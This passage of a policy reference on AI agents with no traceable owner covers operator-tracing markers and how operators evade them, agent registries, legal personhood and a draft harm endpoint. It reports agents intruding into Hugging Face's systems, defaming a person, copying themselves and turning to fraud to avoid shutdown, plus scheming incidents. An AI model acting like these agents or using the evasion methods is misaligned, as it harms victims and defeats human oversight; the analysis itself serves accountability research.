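An operator who filters what the agent reads can easily destroy an exact code. With markers based on meaning, the operator has to remove enough of the right ones. Let n be the number of possible markers, k the number planted and m the number needed for a match. The operator escapes by removing at least k − m + 1 of the planted markers. If the filter always removes the same s markers from the list, the chance of escape is:

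P(escape) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) / C(n, k), summed from i = k − m + 1 to k

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. In the chat test, n was 30, k was 5 and m was 3, so escape meant removing at least three of the five markers. A filter that perfectly removed 15 of the 30 possible markers would succeed half the time. It would have to remove 28 to be certain of success.

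Chocron and colleagues argue that such filtering makes the agent less effective, because the markers are part of the information it needs. In a chat test with nine markers, targeted rewriting made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. The search still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. In a hacking test with six markers, the filter reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

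These performance losses come from different settings than the 19.2% in the table, so they do not show how much performance an operator would lose for that much protection. The loss would also depend on the task. A hacking agent that misreads a number may fail completely, while a scammer's chatbot can often keep a victim talking even if it misreads one.

An operator could instead make the agent ignore any message that might contain enough markers. In the strictest chat test, this discarded 84.0% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

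Operators can also escape tracing in simpler ways. Bollinger and colleagues note that some model providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, which would leave the provider nothing to search. An operator can also spread the work over several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and include one that does not cooperate. Or the operator can download a model and run it without a provider.

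### When no provider keeps a log

Chocron and colleagues' method excludes agents whose operators run the model themselves. It includes open-weight models that a hosting service runs for its customers, because the service can log requests just as a closed model's provider can.

They defend this limit by pointing out that criminals also want the best models and the least work. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. A single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Convenience will probably keep many criminals on hosted services, but the operators with the most to hide have the best reason to switch to downloadable models. The argument about quality is also weaker now that the best downloadable model is only about three months behind.

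When an operator runs an open-weight model themselves instead of through a provider, investigators lose the one outside record of everything the agent read and wrote. If the operator rents a server, the hosting company still has the customer's account and payment records, though it may not know that the customer is running an agent. If the operator uses a computer at home, the remaining leads are the internet connection, the agent's accounts and its money.

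A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that, from the outside, such an agent's activity looks the same as that of a person using the same computer, browser and connection. The engineer also thought that models running on consumer hardware costing less than $5,000 could not be very capable. Four months later, Meta released a model for agentic work that runs on a desktop computer, so that limitation is less reassuring than it was.

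A planted code still has one use. If the police seize a suspect's computer, they may find the code in the agent's saved notes, which would be good evidence that the computer ran the agent. But they would first need another way to find the suspect.

### One agent, several models

Even a complete log may not show which AI system was responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A homeowner lets a Claude app improve a slow internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends small Qwen models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems used a defense contractor's network. The Qwen copies no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the "Claude" that approved the connection.

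An instance is one running copy of a model. An agent's name is usually tied to its accounts and files, while the instances behind it change. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, kept its name when its operator switched models. A provider's log may therefore cover only part of what a named agent did. A planted marker might also lead to a helper instance that only read a message, while an instance at another company decided how to act on it.

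Arbel and colleagues call the task of connecting each AI action to a human "thin identity". It resembles what banks must do under know-your-customer rules. For this purpose, investigators do not have to decide whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen, as long as they can connect all of them to the same person.

"Thick identity" means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues also want this because the human behind an agent may be dead, bankrupt or in another country. Even a careful owner can't supervise every decision, and punishing someone who could not have prevented the harm doesn't deter anyone.

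One proposal would create a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and its owners would have to disclose their identity. The AI system in charge would hold a digital key and could give its helpers limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat anything done with these credentials as the company's act, whichever model did it.

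The A-corp would pay for damage out of its own assets, and its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to conceal fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongdoing they had ordered.

If an A-corp with $5,000 causes a $40,000 loss through a mistake its owner could not have prevented, the victim would get at most $5,000. If the owner had deliberately kept the company poor to avoid such claims, a court could make the owner pay the other $35,000. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them.

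An A-corp would have helped after the freelancer's death, because the victim could have sued the company and collected from its assets. But it would not guarantee a responsible human, since an owner can be easy to identify and still be unable to stop an AI system that holds the company's key. An operator who wants to hide would also not set up an A-corp voluntarily, which is one reason its proponents want to make it compulsory.

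### What public signals can show

Bollinger and colleagues studied whether people outside governments and AI companies could detect loss of control using open-source intelligence (analysis of publicly available information). They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts for a project at Arcadia Impact. They concluded that this is partly feasible and worth starting now, but that public information alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

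They recommend concentrating on three kinds of evidence:

- conversations with AI systems that users have posted online;
- internet records that show an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself;
- outputs in which a system's explanation of its work does not match what it did.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analyzed more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold. These posts are useful evidence that deployed models misbehave, but collecting them is a poor way to find ownerless agents, because a user who posts a conversation is still there to notice the problem.

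In an interview, a cybersecurity director described traffic to model providers as the most reliable signal available. This traffic can reveal an agent that sends requests to a remote model, but not one that runs on downloaded weights. Many legitimate programmers also generate heavy traffic.

The experts were more skeptical about timing, because an agent that could work day and night can easily keep office hours to look like a person. They had more confidence in what an agent produces. It may do far more than the task requires, for example by disguising an entire program when a human attacker would disguise one part, or it may use state-level skill on a trivial target. The evidence for these signals is thin, because it comes from three experts and there was no confirmed rogue attack to test the signals on.

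These signals help distinguish autonomous activity from activity that a person directs step by step, but they don't show whether an autonomous agent is ownerless or has a hidden operator. An agent whose operator checks it once a month can work as continuously and thoroughly as one whose operator is dead, and an agent with no history on other websites may belong to somebody who values privacy.

More useful signals come from actions that only an operator would take, such as withdrawing money, changing the agent's goal, logging in to the server or reacting when the agent stops working. Outsiders can sometimes see money leaving a cryptocurrency wallet, but usually not who received it. The other signs are mostly in hosting companies' records, so investigators would need those companies' help.

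Public evidence pointed to OpenAI as the owner of the agents on the German wiki, but only insiders and the company's admission confirmed it. An anonymous person running a downloaded model would have left fewer clues and would have had no colleagues who could talk to reporters.

### What a failed search means

Suppose 1,000 agents have caused complaints and 10 of them are ownerless. Investigators fail to trace all 10 ownerless agents to a person, and they also fail for 30% of the 990 owned ones, which is 297. Only 10 of the 307 untraced agents, or about 3%, are ownerless, so it would be a mistake to treat every untraced agent as ownerless.

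The general formula is:

share of untraced agents that are ownerless = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of all agents that are ownerless, and f is the share of owned agents that investigators fail to trace. The table shows how much the result depends on both.

| Ownerless at the start (p) | Search misses 1% of owned agents | Misses 10% | Misses 30% | Misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
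| 5% | 84% | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 45% | 26% |

The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows the true share of ownerless agents. But the table shows that a failed search is strong evidence that an agent has no owner only if searches rarely fail for owned agents. Planted codes might make failures that rare for careless operators who use hosted models. With downloaded weights, the failure rate could be 70% or more, and a failed search would then barely change the initial estimate.

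Further evidence could raise the share of untraced agents that are ownerless. Suppose hosting companies suspend the servers of all 307 untraced agents and ask the customers to prove who they are. Nobody responds for the 10 ownerless agents, but 238 of the 297 hidden operators do, because they want their agents back. That leaves 69 untraced agents, of which 10, or 14%, are ownerless. The companies must ask for proof that an agent could not supply by itself, because an agent with an email account may well answer the message.

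The companies then check when a person last logged in. They find no login in the past 90 days for the 10 ownerless agents and for 20 of the other 59, so 10 of these 30 agents, or 33%, are ownerless. The other 20 probably belong to people who have lost interest, who tend to ignore both their servers and their mail. The two checks therefore overlap, and each further check of the same kind would help less.

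Investigators might also be able to trace an ownerless agent, contrary to what the example implies. Payment records might lead the police to the freelancer's name and then to a death certificate. If the agent was still running and nobody else had its passwords, that would be much better evidence of ownerless operation than a search that found nobody.

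## Proposals to register agents that have no owner

Searching for an agent's owner after an incident is slow and often fails, so several proposals would establish an agent's identity beforehand. This is fairly simple if the operator is willing to give a name. If an agent has no operator, the registrar must either refuse to register it or give it an identity of its own. Refusing treats ownerless operation as a harm in itself, while registering the agent means the authorities act only if it misbehaves.

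### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposes registering such agents. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes between rogue and self-sovereign agents. OpenAI's agents were rogue when they entered Hugging Face's systems, because no human knew of or approved the intrusion. They were not self-sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut them down. There would be no single place to shut down a self-sovereign agent, but it could still earn money honestly.

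However, Ball uses "rogue" in two senses. He calls OpenAI's agents rogue because nobody had approved what they did, but later he uses the word for the harmful self-sovereign agents that he says the law should crack down on. Everything an ownerless agent does is rogue in the first sense, because nobody is there to approve it. His case for tolerating some of these agents therefore requires the second sense.

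Ball thinks a full ban would make matters worse, much as the War on Drugs worsened the problems of the drug trade. He argues that agents that could not work legally would turn to crime. He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. If an agent works for a person, everyone it deals with could see whose it is, so people would need identifiers too. Agents without an owner would have their own identifiers. If one committed crimes, the authorities could freeze its assets and shut it out of the legal economy, while law-abiding agents could go on trading.

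People could still post anonymously on social media under this system, but they could not anonymously rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do, even if they obey the law. He suggests limits on buying real estate and operating machinery, because he does not want these agents to buy up the houses on his block and bulldoze them. An agent able to drive a bulldozer might be allowed to do so only if a human were responsible for it. He therefore considers ownerless operation a good reason to withhold some powers, though he does not count it as a harm.

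It is unclear what an identifier should be attached to. Ball considers giving a whole model family one identifier, so that if ownerless agents running a model committed enough crimes, all ownerless agents running it would be blacklisted. AI systems may soon do most of the research at AI companies, and he hopes the threat of blacklisting would encourage those systems to align their successors well. The idea suits open-weight models poorly because anyone can retrain them. If copies of Qwen3 retrained to commit fraud did so often enough, honest ownerless agents running Alibaba's original version would be blacklisted too, and Alibaba could do nothing about the retrained copies.

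His other option is to give each running agent its own identifier, which avoids collective punishment. But an agent that can copy itself could abandon a blacklisted identity and apply for a new one, unless registration were expensive or difficult.

### Are self-sovereign agents inevitable?

Ball calls the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable. He argues that the abilities they need are commercially useful or come with greater intelligence, and that any capable agent with a long-term goal may find it rational to protect its money and computing power. Some people, a few of them wealthy, have also told him that they intend to release swarms of such agents on purpose. He concludes that neither a ban on open weights nor any other regulation would solve the problem, and he finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models, for self-defense.

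The stated plans are the strongest part of this evidence. Only one of these people has to succeed, so it is likely that some self-sovereign agents will exist at some point. The plans do not show that such agents will be numerous or last long, and Ball himself says there may be comparatively few if working alone does not pay. Published accounts of agents that tried to cover their own costs suggest that so far it mostly has not paid.

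Many Chinese experts doubt the more dramatic forecasts, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They think these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and shutdowns. This objection is convincing for agents that rent servers and hold ordinary accounts, but less so for an agent that has hijacked other people's machines, since the owners may not know there is an agent to limit.

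One reader of Ball's essay was angry that people at AI companies call an outcome inevitable while helping to bring it about. The complaint points to a gap in Ball's argument, because a law that cannot prevent every self-sovereign agent could still reduce their number, as laws against theft reduce theft. A ban could also apply to people who launch such agents rather than to the agents themselves. Ball thinks deliberate releases may one day be considered crimes. Punishing the people responsible would not deprive any existing agent of honest work, so his argument about the drug trade does not apply to this kind of ban.

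Ball's forecast that a ban would create criminals is also weaker than it looks. He expects competition to push pay for online piecework down to subsistence level, and he expects many self-sovereign agents to commit crimes because crime can pay better. Suppose an agent costs $168 a week to run and could earn $175 honestly or $1,000 by fraud. Its profit would be $7 a week from honest work, or $364 a year, and $832 a week from fraud, so about three days of fraud would match a year of honest profit. The threat of losing legal work would hardly deter such an agent, though freezing its assets might if the authorities could find them in time.

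A ban could push an agent into crime only if the agent prefers honest work but will do anything to avoid shutdown. An Automaton running low on credits might be such an agent. An agent that refuses to commit crimes would run out of money under a ban and stop. How many agents would turn to crime is an empirical question, and Ball says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect.

### An application with no owner to name

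*Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a way for an ownerless agent to register itself and get paid. Morrison published it in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, the form in which people circulate ideas for internet standards. It is one person's independent submission, not a standard, and counts only as work in progress until it expires on 8 January 2027.

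Under most proposals for agent identity, an agent proves its authority with a delegation chain. A company might authorize an employee, who authorizes an agent, which authorizes a helper. Anyone dealing with the helper can follow the chain back to the company at its root. Of the four other drafts Morrison reviews, one requires a verifiable person or organization at the root. The other three allow for agents that act on their own behalf, but do not explain how such an agent would register and be paid.

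In Morrison's version the agent is its own root. Registration has five steps:

1. The agent submits a signed statement that names itself as both the applicant and the beneficiary. The field in its credential for the person or organization it represents is empty.
2. The register replies with a demand for payment.
3. The agent pays from money it already holds.
4. The agent applies again with proof of payment, and the register adds the statement to a permanent log if it passes the register's other checks.
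5. The register issues a receipt, and the agent can now earn money.

The agent earns a share of the fee each time another party pays to look up its identity record. Morrison does not specify prices, but this income seems unlikely to cover an agent's running costs. If its share were 5 cents, the agent would need 3,360 paid lookups a week to cover a model bill of $168.

An agent could try to cheat by paying for lookups of its own record. Morrison therefore recommends that a register refuse to credit an agent for paying itself, deduct fees so that passing money around in a circle loses money, and limit an agent's total earnings in proportion to the fees it has paid. That limit would also affect honest agents. If the limit were twice the fees, an agent that had paid $20 could earn at most $40, enough to run the model for less than two days.

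The greater weakness is that a computer can easily check that the owner field is empty, but not why. A hidden operator could leave it blank and collect the agent's income without giving a name. Nothing in the register would then distinguish ownerless agents from agents with hidden operators. One of the recommended safeguards might expose some hidden operators if the register demands "proof-of-personhood", because a truly ownerless agent could not honestly provide it. But the register may instead demand proof of computing work, which either kind of agent could supply.

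A register can withdraw an agent's right to earn without deleting its entry from the log. This would be useful after a fraud, but it only stops payments made through the register. The agent keeps running, and no human becomes responsible for it. Morrison treats the absence of an owner as missing paperwork rather than a harm.

### China's agent policy and what it requires

China is planning a register on a much larger scale. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's website, calls it "implementation guidelines", and Geopolitechs, which translates the full text, calls it Implementation Opinions. The policy distinguishes three tiers of decisions:

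- those that only the user may make;
- those that an agent may make if the user authorizes them;
- those that an agent may make by itself.

Users keep the right to know what an agent does by itself and to make the final decision about it, and agents must not exceed what users have authorized. The policy does not assign specific decisions to the tiers, so paying a bill, for example, could belong to any of them.

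The requirement that the user have the final say comes closer to a rule against ownerless operation than anything Ball or Morrison proposes, because a dead user can't exercise it. The rule on authorization restricts ownerless operation much less. The hobbyist's forgotten card-trading agent stays within its authorization as long as it trades honestly, even if nobody is watching. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog and to stop asking for guidance, so it is debatable whether even its attack on Scott Shambaugh exceeded its authorization.

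The policy also tells officials to "explore" platforms where agents would register and receive digital identities. These platforms would record each agent's developer, deployment, technical interfaces and compliance certificates. The list does not include the operator, who matters most when the developer has published the weights and does not know who is using them.

Seven technical documents followed on 26 June. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration provider would verify each agent and give it an account, a unique code and credentials, which the provider could later suspend or revoke. Two agents would have to authenticate each other before working together, so an agent without valid credentials could not take part. The explanation does not require the code to be traceable to a person, so whether it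 is would depend on what the registration provider asks for.

The seven documents are only guidance. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a bulletin for European companies, reports that the standards authority plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. News coverage can make the system sound more complete than it is. For example, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state broadcaster's description of a unified identity framework "for all AI agents".

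Another mandatory standard, on basic security requirements for agent applications, is still being drafted. In a notice of 27 June, the standards authority ordered the work and allowed 18 months for it, which would end in late December 2027 (国家标准委, 2026). The notice imposes no requirements on people who run agents.

Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, sees the May policy as a supporting document for the government's wider plan to spread AI through the economy. He thinks it is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, and he expects legislation to follow. The policy contains no fines and no deadline for registering, which supports his reading. Regulators of sensitive sectors are to introduce filing, testing and recalls, but in accordance with existing laws.

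Other Chinese rules already have more force. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customized humanlike agents before rules on such services took effect on 15 July. In September the country's highest court issued 24 articles on AI disputes, which cover fault, platform liability and who has to prove what, and which draw on existing laws, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others have also promised to build verification systems for agents, in a convention described in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

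| Text | Date in 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions on agents | 8 May | Government policy, with no registration duty of its own |
| Seven documents on connecting agents | 26 June | Guidance; identity codes may become mandatory |
| Security requirements for agent applications | Ordered on 27 June | Mandatory once issued, but still in preparation |
| Rules on humanlike AI services | 15 July | In force, but about a different subject |
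| Court opinion on AI disputes | 7 September | Guides judges in applying existing law |
| Industry convention on agents | 4 November | Voluntary |

None of these texts yet requires a private person in China to register an agent that runs on a downloaded model. If identity codes become mandatory, an unregistered agent would violate the rules whether or not it had an owner, so a missing code would not be evidence of ownerless operation.

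### Tying an agent to a verified person

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, make no provision for ownerless agents. They argue that tying every agent to a person or organization is the only workable approach, because AI systems have no legal status of their own and the law attributes an agent's acts to whoever it acts for. A password proves only that somebody has it, so their proposed system also checks who is operating the agent and which program is running.

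The owner first stores biometric data, such as a fingerprint, in the agent's settings, which the agent checks before letting anyone operate it. The owner then proves their identity to an approved institution, which issues a credential. They use this credential to register themselves and the agent on a blockchain, where anyone can look up the link between the two without learning the owner's name. A court that wanted the name would presumably have to ask the institution.

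The program's code also gets a digital fingerprint, which serves as the agent's identifier. When another party wants to deal with the agent, the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the registered program is the one running and reveals nothing else, including the code or private settings. A second proof shows that the owner has permitted the task. Lin and colleagues built a prototype in which checking a proof takes milliseconds.

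An operator who runs a downloaded model with open-source agent software could omit every part of this.

| Part | What it establishes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric check | The registered owner is operating the agent | Anyone with access to the machine can operate it |
| Registration | A verified person is linked to the agent | There is no public record of an owner |
| Proof of the program | Nobody has swapped the registered code | The operator can change the code unnoticed |
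| Proof of permission | The owner allowed this task | Others have to take the agent's word for it |

The agent would still work without the proofs. Shops, banks and hosting companies that demanded them would refuse to deal with it, and if enough did so, this could keep it out of much ordinary business. But it could still send emails, publish a blog post about a stranger or break into a server. The small firm that paid the false invoice would have been protected only if it had asked for proof before paying.

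Registration also does not guarantee that the person on record controls the agent. Someone might accept $50 from a stranger to register an agent, provide a fingerprint when necessary, and have no idea what the agent does. Investigators would at least have a name to start from, but that person might not be able to stop the agent.

A registered owner can also die, so it would help if the owner's permission had an expiry date. Suppose the invented freelancer had to renew it every 20 days after setting up the agent on day 10. The freelancer renews it on day 30 and dies on day 40. The permission lapses on day 50, ten days before the agent copies itself and 25 days before the firm pays the invoice. From then on, every company that checks permissions would turn the agent away, even if nobody knew the freelancer was dead. Renewal would also catch neglected agents, because a hobbyist who has stopped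 reading an agent's messages probably won't renew. It could not stop an agent that can operate without the companies that check permissions.

### Suing the agent

Registration does not compensate a victim, and an ordinary lawsuit requires a defendant. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider a case like the freelancer's, in which an AI system harms someone years after its owner's death and no one is legally responsible. They call this an accountability gap and suggest filling it with a limited form of legal personhood.

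These proposals are modeled on maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind companies in uncooperative countries, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. The court can do this without deciding that the ship is conscious, and in the same way it could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

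Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly so that people would have duties toward it. An ownerless agent that harms people instead needs duties of its own that a court can enforce. It also needs what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable identity through which others can contact and penalize it. A cryptographic key or registration with an authority could provide one.

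Arresting the agent has a big advantage over the other proposals, because the court does not have to decide whether the owner is dead or hiding. A hidden operator who wants the seized money back has a reason to come forward. If nobody does, the victim can still collect from that money. This approach does not make ownerless operation an offense, and the court acts only after someone has been harmed.

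In other ways an agent is much harder to arrest than a ship. A ship is a single valuable object that has to enter a port, while an agent running on open weights may have copies on many machines, and the weights are worth nothing at auction because anyone can download them. The agent's funds may also be small, since few such agents seem to earn more than they spend. A bank can freeze an account, and the issuers of some stablecoins can block a wallet, but to seize other cryptocurrencies a court usually needs the secret key, which might be locked inside a sealed processor.

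Suppose the firm lost $4,000 to the false invoice and the agent's wallet contains $900. Seizing the wallet would leave the firm $3,100 short. Qu and colleagues, who defined the self-sovereign agent, would therefore freeze such an agent's assets and also hold the people who enabled it liable. The firm could then claim the rest from the freelancer's estate. If the hosting company had received complaints about the agent and ignored them, the firm might also have a claim against it.

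### Legal identity as a liability shield

If an agent can owe money in its own name, the person who launched it may be able to avoid paying. Suppose Lena sets up an agent that sells worthless investment advice. She leaves the owner field empty when she registers it, and each week it sends its profits to a wallet that nobody connects with her. After six months she has received $60,000. The customers, who have lost $200,000, sue and find $300 in the agent's wallet. If the law treats the agent as the only debtor, they recover 15 cents for every $100 they lost.

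Companies with limited liability create a similar risk, but their owners are usually on record, as they would be for the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose. If an agent is registered without an owner, the court has nobody to pursue. Morrison's safeguards would not help, because they cover how money reaches the agent, not where it goes afterward.

Lena could also try the same thing openly by launching the agent under her own name, destroying the only key that could stop it, and arguing that she can't be responsible for something she doesn't control. A legal identity for the agent would make that argument sound more respectable. The best answer is to base her liability on her decision, made while she was still in control, to launch an agent that nobody could stop. The agent's assets would then be an additional source of compensation, and she would owe whatever they did not cover.

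Such a rule must carefully define who enabled an agent. The definition should clearly include Lena. If it covered everyone whose work the agent depended on, it would also include the model's developer, who may have published the weights years earlier and never heard of Lena. The register is a harder case because it accepted a fee from an agent whose application named no owner.

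## What the cases show about each harm endpoint

A rule that makes Lena pay for her agent's fraud applies only after her customers have lost their money. To act earlier, authorities would have to recognize a dangerous agent before the damage is complete, and which agents count as dangerous depends on which of the four candidate endpoints they use.

In the table of main cases, both Automaton rows assume an honest agent running on Qwen3. A named creator still funds the agent at low self-sovereignty. At high self-sovereignty, which is so far hypothetical, the agent funds and copies itself, and its anonymous creator has kept no key. The escaped copy is a Qwen3 model on a hijacked machine, and whoever launched it has lost the key that would stop it.

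| Case | Who permitted it? | Who directs it? | Who can stop it? | Who answers for it? | No developer authorization | Outside anyone's control | No responsible human | Completed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face agents | OpenAI permitted the test, nobody the intrusion | OpenAI set the task, the agents chose the steps | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | No | No | Yes, copied private data |
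| MJ Rathbun | The operator permitted the blog | The operator, loosely | The operator | Nobody by name | Unknown | No | Unclear | Yes, to a reputation |
| Thai intrusion | The attackers, not the ministry | The attackers | The attackers | Nobody so far | Unknown | No | Unclear | Stolen passwords, no known loss of documents |
| Automaton, low self-sovereignty | The creator | The creator set the goal | The creator or the host | The creator | No | No | No | No |
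| Automaton, high self-sovereignty | The creator, at launch | Nobody now; the original goal remains | No single party | Nobody | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Escaped copy | The launcher, not the machine's owner | Nobody now; the original prompt remains | The machine's owner, who does not know about it | The launcher, if traced | No | Not this copy, perhaps the whole line | Yes | Stolen computing time |

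### Where each endpoint goes wrong

Only the Hugging Face agents, where OpenAI was both developer and operator, clearly meet the endpoint of lacking developer authorization. The ownerless Automaton does not meet it. Qwen3's license lets anyone run the model, so lack of authorization can't serve as a warning sign there. Under stricter licenses, the endpoint produces false alarms, such as a cloud company that resells Kimi K3 without a contract. It can't be assessed for Rathbun or the Thai intrusion because nobody has named the models.

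An analyst who counts only agents that nobody can control will miss agents that somebody could stop but doesn't. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The card-trading agent that the hobbyist forgot about is a passive case. The hobbyist still has the password, so the agent can still be controlled, no matter how long it goes unwatched.

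People can also check on an agent and leave it running, as OpenAI's staff did after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" for OpenAI's agents: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that OpenAI set the goal, and a "no" in the control column is defensible, but Hugging Face still lost private data.

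The absence of a responsible human is a better sign of neglect, but it leaves out crimes that somebody is directing. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker called knaithe who used DeepSeek and the Hermes agent software to break into systems, directing the operation through the messaging app Telegram. Western AI services had refused such work. If police identified and arrested the hacker, the agent would prove to have had a responsible human all along, but the victims would be no better off. A threat model therefore needs a separate endpoint for directed misuse, which could sensibly be set at the attempted break-in or fraud. Ownerless operation is also hard to observe, because most agents that investigators fail to trace probably have hidden operators.

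Completed damage is the easiest endpoint to defend as a harm, but by then it is too late to prevent it. The Record reports that Hunt.io traced the activity in Thailand back to at least mid-to-late June, while the Thai authorities did not hear of it until 15 July. For about a month the attackers stole passwords and mapped the ministry's network, apparently without taking any documents. An analyst who counted only lost documents would have recorded no harm in those weeks, when the ministry could still have protected its files.

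Safety engineers call a state that may lead to harm a hazard, and people often describe loss of control as one. Ownerless operation is also a hazard. A threat model can still use it as an endpoint if it predicts later damage well enough, much as a drug trial can use blood pressure, but nobody has yet measured how well ownerless operation predicts damage.

### Three tests of a responsible human

A responsible human has to pass three tests, and it is possible to fail any one of them while passing the others.

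- **Identifiable:** a court could find out who the person is by demanding records. An anonymous operator fails only this test if they can switch the agent off and have left $50,000 with an insurer for anyone it harms.
- **Able to stop the agent:** Carl, who launched a worm and lost the key to its stop command, fails only this test if he confesses and pays for the damage.
- **Answerable:** a court could make the person pay or punish them. If prosecutors named the Thai attackers but their home country refused to hand them over or enforce a judgment, the attackers would fail only this test.

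The insured operator is unusual because victims can claim money from a deposit without knowing whose it was. Normally, nobody can sue an operator who can't be identified, as Scott Shambaugh found with Rathbun's operator. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could similarly require self-sovereign agents to carry insurance or post a bond.

The same person or organization should have to pass all three tests. Otherwise an operator could hire one person to give their name and another to hold the insurance, while secretly keeping the off switch. A company can still divide the work among its employees, because a court can order the company as a whole to stop the agent.

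### What being in control requires

Having a password is a weak form of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude anything that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. In their account, being in control requires:

- setting goals, and changing them when circumstances change;
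- a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings throw up, which they call requisite variety;
- subordinate systems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with one's own.

A dead operator can no longer set goals. An operator in a coma can't either, but may recover and take charge again. Lena, who destroyed the only key to her agent, may keep receiving the profits she wanted, but she can't change the agent's goal if she comes to regret that goal. She therefore lacks an ability that control requires, even though the agent is doing exactly what she asked.

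The control loop can break at different points. The forgetful hobbyist could intervene but notices nothing. OpenAI's staff noticed a problem on 27 June but made a poor decision. Rathbun's operator had arranged to stay informed by reading the agent's blog, and the personality file that Shambaugh published told the agent to inform its user whenever it changed the file. The operator still did not know when two of the combative lines had appeared, so the monitoring was not working well.

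Requisite variety includes speed of response. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that can't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater, because it measures the temperature only once a year. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A hobbyist who logs in once a year can stop a fraudulent agent but won't do so in time. If the agent cheats buyers of $500 a day, a daily check limits the loss to about $500, and a monthly check to about $15,000.

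Alignment can fail even when an operator is watching closely. An agent that commits fraud to pay its server bill is pursuing a subgoal that defeats an honest operator's purpose.

Requiring a responsible human to have full control in this sense would be too strict. OpenAI lacked it in July 2026, and so does anyone whose agent makes a serious mistake. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, noting that a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep. An operator likewise does not need to approve every step, but does need some way to learn that the agent is causing trouble. Otherwise they will never use the off switch. The owner of a hijacked television box can unplug it at any moment, but fails the test because they have no way to learn that it is causing trouble.

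### A draft endpoint

The following definition is this reference's own synthesis. No law or paper discussed here contains it.

An AI agent reaches the harm endpoint when it meets two conditions. It must have acted on other people's computers, money or information for 14 days in a row, or for one day if it is copying itself to machines without their owners' consent. Throughout that time, there must also have been no single person or organization that was identifiable, able to learn of a problem and stop the agent, and answerable for it. Investigators may conclude that the endpoint was reached only if two independent pieces of evidence, not counting a failed search for the operator, indicate that there was no such person or organization.

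The 14-day limit is a compromise. In the invented case of the freelancer, who died on day 40, the agent would reach the endpoint on day 54, six days before it copies itself and 21 days before the small firm pays the false invoice. A 30-day limit would expire on day 70, after the copies had spread. A limit of two or three days would catch many operators who were only ill or traveling. Copying calls for a shorter limit, though even one day leaves an agent time to make several copies.

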